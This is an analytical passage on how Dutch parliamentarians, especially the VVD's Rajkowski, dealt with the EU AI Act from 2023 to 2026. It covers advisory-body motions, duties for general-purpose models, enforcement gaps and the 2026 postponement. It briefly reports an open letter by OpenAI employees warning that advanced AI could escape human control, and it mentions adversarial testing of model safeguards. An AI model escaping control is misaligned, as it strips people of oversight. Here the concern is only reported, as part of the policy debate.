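The cabinet gave the clearest statement of the Dutch position in answers to D66 and the SP dated 1 December, which the Tweede Kamer published. It wanted binding duties in the Act because foundation models could carry inherent risks. It said all foundation models should meet transparency requirements, and providers of the larger and more complex ones should preferably also have to analyse and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to public safety and human rights. The cabinet wanted strong European supervision and considered codes of practice insufficient on their own, but would accept enforceable codes that worked out legal requirements. In October it had still listed compulsory self-regulation as one possible approach.

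Across the three rounds, the VVD group mostly wanted clearer rules and faster action. It came closest to asking for lighter rules when it raised concerns about proportionality for small and new firms, but it asked for help with compliance, not exemptions. It wanted an additional duty for providers of general-purpose AI but never said whether that duty should go beyond sharing information. It was silent in November on the plan by France, Germany and Italy, so its view of that plan is unclear.

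A vote on 18 October gives some further evidence. In a plenary debate that day, Van Weerdenburg tabled a motion asking the government to focus on the risks of applications instead of models and to seek a narrow definition of general-purpose AI. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Telecomraad (informeel) 23-24 oktober 2023* (2023), Van Huffelen advised against it because the cabinet wanted a broad definition and attention to the risks of models. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Telecomraad (informeel) 23-24 oktober 2023* (2023) lists eight groups in favour and eight against, and the motion failed. The VVD voted against. It may simply have followed the cabinet's advice, although the ChristenUnie, another governing party, did not follow it.

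### An advisory body for AI

Rajkowski was the only other member to speak in that debate. She said that ChatGPT had brought AI into every Dutch living room, and that it had soon become clear that existing law was not designed to make room for AI's opportunities or deal with its threats. She thought politicians could not avoid lagging behind technology and should not want to, because careful legislation takes time. But she said society was waiting for "direction and protection" in the meantime.

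Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) argued in *Motie van de leden Rajkowski en Dekker-Abdulaziz* that AI sometimes affects society too quickly for the government to wait for extensive research and legislation. They asked the government to examine whether a Dutch advisory body on AI could usefully give advice at short notice, and whether it should be new or part of an existing organisation. The motion did not commit the government to setting one up. Their model was the Cyber Security Council, an independent body that advises on improving cybersecurity in the Netherlands. They added that other European countries had advisory bodies for AI and that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had announced plans for a European one.

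The motion is compatible with the VVD's vote in April against the WRR's coordination centre, since coordinating policy is different from getting quick advice from outside experts. Still, Rajkowski now saw a need that the existing talks among officials did not meet.

Van Huffelen supported the motion and left the decision to the House. She said the cabinet was already designing a "rapid response team" with ministries, academics and NGOs that could intervene quickly as well as advise. She presented this as what the motion suggested, but Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked only about advice. A companion motion by the two MPs was closer to her plan. It asked for an independent rapid response team by the first quarter of 2024, drawn as far as possible from existing working groups. The House voted on the motion for the advisory body the same day, and all sixteen groups that the Tweede Kamer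 lists were in favour.

Despite this support, the advisory body, which was meant to give advice at short notice, was still being planned eight months after the vote. The *Overzicht moties en toezeggingen*, an annex to the Dutch government's vision on generative AI, lists the request for the body among the motions that the vision had wholly or partly addressed, but under the number of the companion motion. In February 2024 GroenLinks-PvdA asked what powers the body would have. It liked the idea of a centre of expertise but thought the debate about values and ethics belonged in the House. The government agreed about the debate in its answer of 27 June 2024, which the Tweede Kamer published. It said that three ministries had held many talks about an advisory council, which had shown that a continuing dialogue with the government mattered most. The ministries were still working out the council's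 powers and studying whether the law on government advisory bodies offered a basis for it. The government did not mention any power to intervene. A new cabinet took office the week after this answer.

In September 2025 Barbara Kathmann of GroenLinks-PvdA and Jesse Six Dijkstra of the centrist party New Social Contract tried again, this time asking the government to set up a council of independent experts instead of requesting a study. They wrote in *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra* (2025) that the government had a blind spot for AI. The House adopted the motion against the advice of state secretary Eddie van Marum.

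In the Dutch government's letter of 9 December 2025, *Plan van aanpak aangenomen ontraden moties*, Van Marum explained that he did not want new structures that would overlap with existing ones. He named six bodies that already gave the government advice and expertise on AI, including the WRR and the Cyber Security Council, Rajkowski's model for a new body. He would carry out the motion through the recently created council for the Dutch digitalisation strategy, in which AI is one of several priorities. The council includes outside experts from business and science, but also members from government.

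This solution fits Rajkowski's motion better than it fits the later one. She had explicitly allowed for an existing organisation, whereas Kathmann and Six Dijkstra had asked for independent AI experts. Van Marum had a point about overlap, but most of the bodies he named are known for long studies, and Rajkowski's concern had been speed. He did not indicate in his letter how fast the digitalisation council could respond to a new development.

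Laurens Dassen of Volt raised the idea again in June 2026. Almost three years after the House unanimously backed Rajkowski's motion, the Netherlands still had no separate AI council. In his *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, Dassen asks the cabinet to "(finally)" set up a council of AI experts from research and practice to advise on technical and political questions. The paper's seventeen proposals also include a tax on companies that replace workers with AI and a stricter AI Act. Dassen calls the government's response to AI too fragmented, noncommittal and slow.

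### The agreement of December 2023

The AI Act negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. Rajkowski was temporarily absent from the House from that day until 29 March 2024, so the VVD's statements about the agreement in those months cannot be attributed to her.

The Parliament got the direct duties it wanted for general-purpose models, which the government summarised in its answers of June 2024, published by the Tweede Kamer. Providers must tell developers who build on their model how it works, and must make clear how they respect copyright. Providers of the most powerful models, those with systemic risks, must also evaluate them and identify and reduce those risks. The evaluation includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to get around a model's safeguards in a secure setting. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to belong to this group if its training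 took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A new AI Office within the Commission enforces the duties, and codes of practice set them out in more detail. Much still depended on those codes. The government could not yet say, for instance, whether a model that consistently gave false information would pose a systemic risk.

The result is close to the list the Dutch cabinet had given the House a week earlier, with transparency for all models, risk duties for the largest, European supervision and codes backed by law. It is impossible to tell how much the Netherlands contributed, since the cabinet kept the negotiating positions confidential and the Parliament had wanted binding duties all along. The final Act also addresses the gap that had worried the cabinet. A company that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider, even if it does not change the technology.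 The duty to share information, which the VVD group had asked about in October, now also benefits developers who build on a model for low-risk purposes.

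## After adoption: OpenAI, enforcement and the VVD's call for delay, 2024–2026

Rajkowski returned to the House on 29 March 2024, about two weeks after the European Parliament adopted the AI Act. She was again the VVD's spokesperson on digital affairs, but only for three months. The negotiations were over, and members asked who would enforce the Act and whether Europe could build more AI of its own.

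### Computing power for start-ups

In January 2024 the Commission presented a package to help AI start-ups, partly by opening the EU's public supercomputers to them. The VVD group submitted questions about it on 17 April, and the minister answered on 8 May. The Tweede Kamer's published report again attributes the questions to the group, so it is not certain that they were Rajkowski's.

The group asked how many Dutch start-ups worked on AI and how this compared with other member states. The minister counted 800, 87 of which had grown out of scientific research. Companies using AI had attracted €2.2 billion in venture capital between 2019 and 2023, 15% of all such investment in young Dutch companies. The share was also 15% in Europe as a whole and 22% in the United States.

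The group also asked whether start-ups got enough help with the rules on AI, a concern it had raised since 2021. The minister pointed to information from supervisors and to sandboxes, where the Act gives small firms priority if they meet the entry conditions. On AI chips, the minister wrote that Dutch industry was strong in the machines that make chips but weaker in chip design. Several Dutch start-ups did design chips that run AI inside a device, such as a security camera, instead of in a data centre.

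GroenLinks-PvdA asked more about the conditions attached to public computing power, including who would get priority when capacity was scarce and how anyone would check that start-ups trained their models on lawfully obtained data. It also asked whether the Netherlands could build up an AI sector without its own AI supercomputer. The minister thought it could, because Dutch companies could apply for time on European supercomputers, but expected a Dutch one to help attract data and talent. The cabinet was already exploring the idea, and Rajkowski took it up in June.

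### Seven questions about OpenAI

On 4 June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter warning that advanced AI could deepen inequality, spread misinformation and, in the worst case, escape human control. They asked AI companies not to punish employees who raised such concerns. The Dutch broadcaster NOS reported the letter under a headline describing OpenAI as reckless and oversight as lacking.

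Six days later, Rajkowski put seven questions to the government under her own name in *Vragen van het lid Rajkowski (VVD)* (2024). She asked how the minister viewed the dangers of inequality and disinformation, and what other dangers the minister saw. She did not mention loss of control or the protection of employees who speak out.

Her main concern was that the Act would not fully apply for several years, while companies were already releasing what she called "society-changing techniques". She asked whether it might be desirable to supervise them now and intervene where necessary. She also asked whether the state could act against conduct before the Act made it illegal. These questions went further than her motion of March 2023, which had asked only for a list of harms and talks with organisations.

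In the other questions, she asked for quick progress on the advisory body she had proposed in 2023. She also asked whether the minister would talk to the Commission about getting OpenAI to disclose more about "a number of matters". She suggested that the Netherlands could host an AI factory, the EU's name for a publicly backed supercomputing centre where companies and researchers can develop AI. She thought this would strengthen the digital economy and support European AI built around public values.

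By the time the answers arrived on 9 September, the Schoof cabinet had been in office since July, and the VVD had moved Rajkowski to asylum, migration, racism and the intelligence service AIVD. The new minister of economic affairs, Dirk Beljaarts, came from the PVV, so the answers are not evidence of what VVD ministers thought.

### The government's answers

In the published exchange, *Vragen van het lid Rajkowski (VVD)* (Rajkowski and Beljaarts, 2024), Beljaarts wrote that the government could not enforce the Act's future rules early, because it could take legal action against an activity only once it was illegal. But he said some of that conduct might already break other laws. Equal treatment law covers an employer whose AI discriminates between applicants. Administrative law requires public bodies to give sound reasons for their decisions, including those they make with AI. Privacy regulators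 had used the GDPR to obtain extra safeguards in ChatGPT.

He could hardly have answered differently, since a state that punishes conduct before outlawing it breaks a basic principle of law. The existing laws he listed cover a good deal of the harm Rajkowski had in mind, but they do much less about the risks of powerful models themselves. For example, none requires developers to test a new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

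Until the Act applied, Beljaarts relied mostly on preparation and voluntary steps. The Commission had launched an AI Pact, in which organisations could promise to comply early, and the G7 had a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Two Dutch supervisors, the AP's algorithms department and the digital infrastructure inspectorate RDI, had received €3.1 million in 2024 to prepare for their new work. Beljaarts also defended the waiting period, because developers and users needed it to get ready.

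On disinformation, he pointed to the upcoming requirement to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form, which would help large platforms detect it. The Act also classes AI meant to influence elections as high-risk. On inequality, he mentioned advice that the previous cabinet had requested from the Social and Economic Council, which includes employers and unions. He named no danger as serious as the loss of control that the OpenAI employees had described, although Rajkowski's question was open enough to allow it.

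Beljaarts did not say whether he would raise OpenAI with the Commission. He said the Commission was already talking to model providers while it drew up codes of practice, and could approach a developer if it received signs of harm. From August 2025, providers would have to share information about their models with supervisors and with companies that build on them, which is not the same as making it public. Because Rajkowski had not specified what OpenAI should disclose, Beljaarts could more easily answer in general terms.

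The AI factory was still undecided, and three ministries were comparing the use of existing resources, more investment in shared European facilities, and a facility in the Netherlands. Beljaarts wanted to weigh these options because the costs could be considerable. A year later his successor, Vincent Karremans of the VVD, told the House that the cabinet had announced its commitment to an AI factory, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Formele Telecomraad d.d. 6 juni 2025* (2025). In September 2026 prime minister Rob Jetten said he wanted more investment in AI infrastructure, including AI factories, as the university magazine Advalvas reported in *AI kan het onderwijs verbeteren, denkt premier Jetten* (2026). Rajkowski supported the plan early but did not start it, since the cabinet had written to the House about the three options six days before she asked.

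### A ban without a supervisor

Beljaarts also described a period, which Rajkowski had not asked about, when the law would ban some practices but no supervisor could enforce the bans. The Act's prohibitions would apply six months after it entered into force, but member states had another six months to arrange supervision and penalties. He said the prohibitions would apply from 1 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from 1 August 2025. The dates in Article 113 of the Act are 2 February and 2 August.

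The Act prohibits, for example, scraping facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build a recognition database. A company that did this in March 2025 would have broken the law, because the Act applies directly in every member state. But no Dutch supervisor could have investigated or fined it under the Act, since such powers need a basis in a Dutch statute. Someone whose photo the company had scraped could have gone to a civil court. Beljaarts added that a supervisor could, if necessary, enforce the rules retroactively once a law had appointed it, though he did not say whether this included fines.

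The civil courts offered a limited remedy. People had to know that a system had harmed them, be able to prove it and be willing to pay for a lawsuit. This was especially difficult with manipulative AI, another prohibited practice, because it can work without the victim noticing.

The gap also lasted much longer than six months. On 20 April 2026, state secretary Aerdts told the House that the Dutch implementing law would probably come too late (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, 2026). The cabinet had accepted this to design the supervision carefully. More than fourteen months after the prohibitions began to apply, the draft was only entering a six-week public consultation. It still had to go to the Council of State for advice and pass both houses of parliament, and the cabinet could not submit it before finding the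 money.

In the meantime, supervisors could still enforce other laws. The AP could act against the scraping of faces under the GDPR, because photos of identifiable people are personal data, and the consumer authority could act against algorithms that mislead customers. The gap mattered most for practices that no other law covers. Aerdts noted that manipulation often, but not always, involves personal data.

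The draft law names ten supervisors, whose work the AP and the RDI would coordinate. The AP would enforce nearly all the prohibitions, the transparency duties and most of the high-risk rules, while sector supervisors would oversee AI in the products they already know. The labour inspectorate, for instance, would check AI in professional machinery. The role for sector supervisors fits Rajkowski's argument of January 2023 that supervisors need to know the sector.

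For OpenAI there was a separate delay in enforcement, because the Commission, not the member states, supervises general-purpose models. Beljaarts wrote that the Commission could demand compliance after a year. Under Article 113, however, only the providers' duties began in August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them, including by fines, began on 2 August 2026, more than two years after Rajkowski had asked how Europe could put pressure on OpenAI.

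### The VVD and the case for a pause

After July 2024, other VVD members spoke for the party on the Act, and they sought to ease regulation rather than intervene early. On 14 May 2025 Martens-America and Vermeer (2025), in *Motie van de leden Martens-America en Vermeer*, asked the government to take the lead in Europe on an "omnibus" for digital legislation, a single law that amends several others. Claire Martens-America belongs to the VVD and Henk Vermeer to the farmers' party BBB. They wanted simpler rules, less paperwork and, "where relevant", pauses in implementation, with explicit attention to the AI Act. They cited Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, according to which the Act could undermine AI development in the EU.

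The words "where relevant" let the government decide which rules to pause, if any. In the plenary debate of 2 September 2025, Alexander Valize of the PVV went further with a motion asking the government to press for a pause in the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems until clear technical and legal standards existed. The motion cited dozens of European technology companies and other parties that had called for a two-year pause.

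Valize argued that companies that had invested in compliance could have to invest again if the Commission then published a standard with different requirements. He said this could put some firms out of business, while others might become tied to one supplier or lose ground to foreign competitors. His case was strongest for high-risk systems, because the rules for them did not yet apply. The rules for general-purpose models had applied for a month, so a pause would have released providers from duties they were already supposed to meet.

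Karremans had asked AI entrepreneurs about the Act, and they told him that the vagueness of some of its terms was more of a problem than the Act itself, because they were unsure whether they complied. He concluded that stopping now would keep most of the Act in place along with its ambiguities. He preferred to clarify the terms in Brussels, set up a desk at the Netherlands Enterprise Agency where companies could ask whether a product complied, and get the sandboxes running. He did not rule out supporting a pause later and said Valize had a valid point.

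Valize and Karremans were closer than their conclusions suggest. Both wanted clearer terms, and Valize's motion made that clarity a condition for enforcement. A pause would have spared companies the cost of guessing what the terms meant in the meantime, but it would not have clarified them, and it might have reduced the pressure on the Commission to do so. Karremans relied on his own conversations with entrepreneurs, so it is hard to know how widely the view he reported was shared.

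Barbara Kathmann of GroenLinks-PvdA, the only other member to speak, did not address the motion directly. She called the AI Act and the EU's laws on online platforms the first careful steps towards a better digital world. President Trump had threatened countries that regulate big tech, and she asked whether the minister would defend Europe's democratic decisions. Karremans replied that the Netherlands fully supported enforcing European technology law. Nobody discussed how a pause would affect people whose job applications or benefit claims are decided with the help of high-risk systems.

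With Valize's consent, Karremans called the motion "untimely", meaning that he wanted to see the results of his other steps first, though he could have advised against it. The House rejected the motion a week later. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Formele Telecomraad d.d. 6 juni 2025* (2025) lists the VVD, BBB, JA21, FVD and PVV in favour and all other groups against.

The VVD voted for a pause that its own minister considered premature. No VVD member had spoken in the debate, so the motion by Martens-America and Vermeer is the best evidence available of the party's reasons. In October 2023 the VVD group had written that it did not want to delay the Act unnecessarily, and it had voted against a PVV motion to focus the Act on applications instead of models. Rajkowski was a member of the group in September 2025, but the House records votes by party, so the vote does not show her own view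 of the pause.

### The postponement of 2026

Part of what the VVD had voted for happened anyway. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, mainly to make compliance easier for companies. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin, according to the National Law Review ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already need outside inspection, such as certain medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

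This delay of sixteen and twelve months is shorter than the two years companies had wanted, and it leaves the duties for general-purpose models in place. The VVD's influence on it cannot be isolated, since governments and companies across Europe had asked for more time and the House had rejected Valize's motion. The delay suited the Dutch government, which gained time to pass its late implementing law before the high-risk rules apply. Job applicants have to wait longer for the Act's requirements on training data and human oversight, although the GDPR and equal treatment law still apply.

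The amendment also made the Act stricter in one respect. From 2 December 2026 it bans "nudification" apps, which use AI to produce fake nude images, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Rajkowski had called for a partial ban on deepfakes in 2022, and the new bans are closer to that than the original Act's duty to disclose deepfakes was.

### Rajkowski's return to digital subjects

Rajkowski was on leave from 31 March to 20 July 2026 and was replaced by Ruud Verkuijlen, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Mededelingen* (2026). Her leave covered most of the four months before the amendment took effect. After the 2025 election, she had already given up her full seat on the Digital Affairs committee to her VVD colleague Wendel and become a substitute, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Regeling van werkzaamheden*.

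By November she was back and working on technology again. On 9 November, during the debate on the economic affairs budget for 2027, she tabled three motions. *Motie van de leden Rajkowski en El Boujdaini* (Rajkowski and El Boujdaini, 2026) concerns talks with employers about the "AI maturity" of their workers. *Motie van het lid Rajkowski c.s. over een pilot* (Rajkowski and Ceder, 2026) proposes a trial of a "Dutch Tech Force". *Motie van het lid Rajkowski c.s. over onderzoek naar mogelijkheden* (Rajkowski and Beckerman, 2026) calls for the government to examine how the police could notify victims of cybercrime more often. The subjects are close to her old portfolio, but none of the motions proposes changing or delaying the AI Act.
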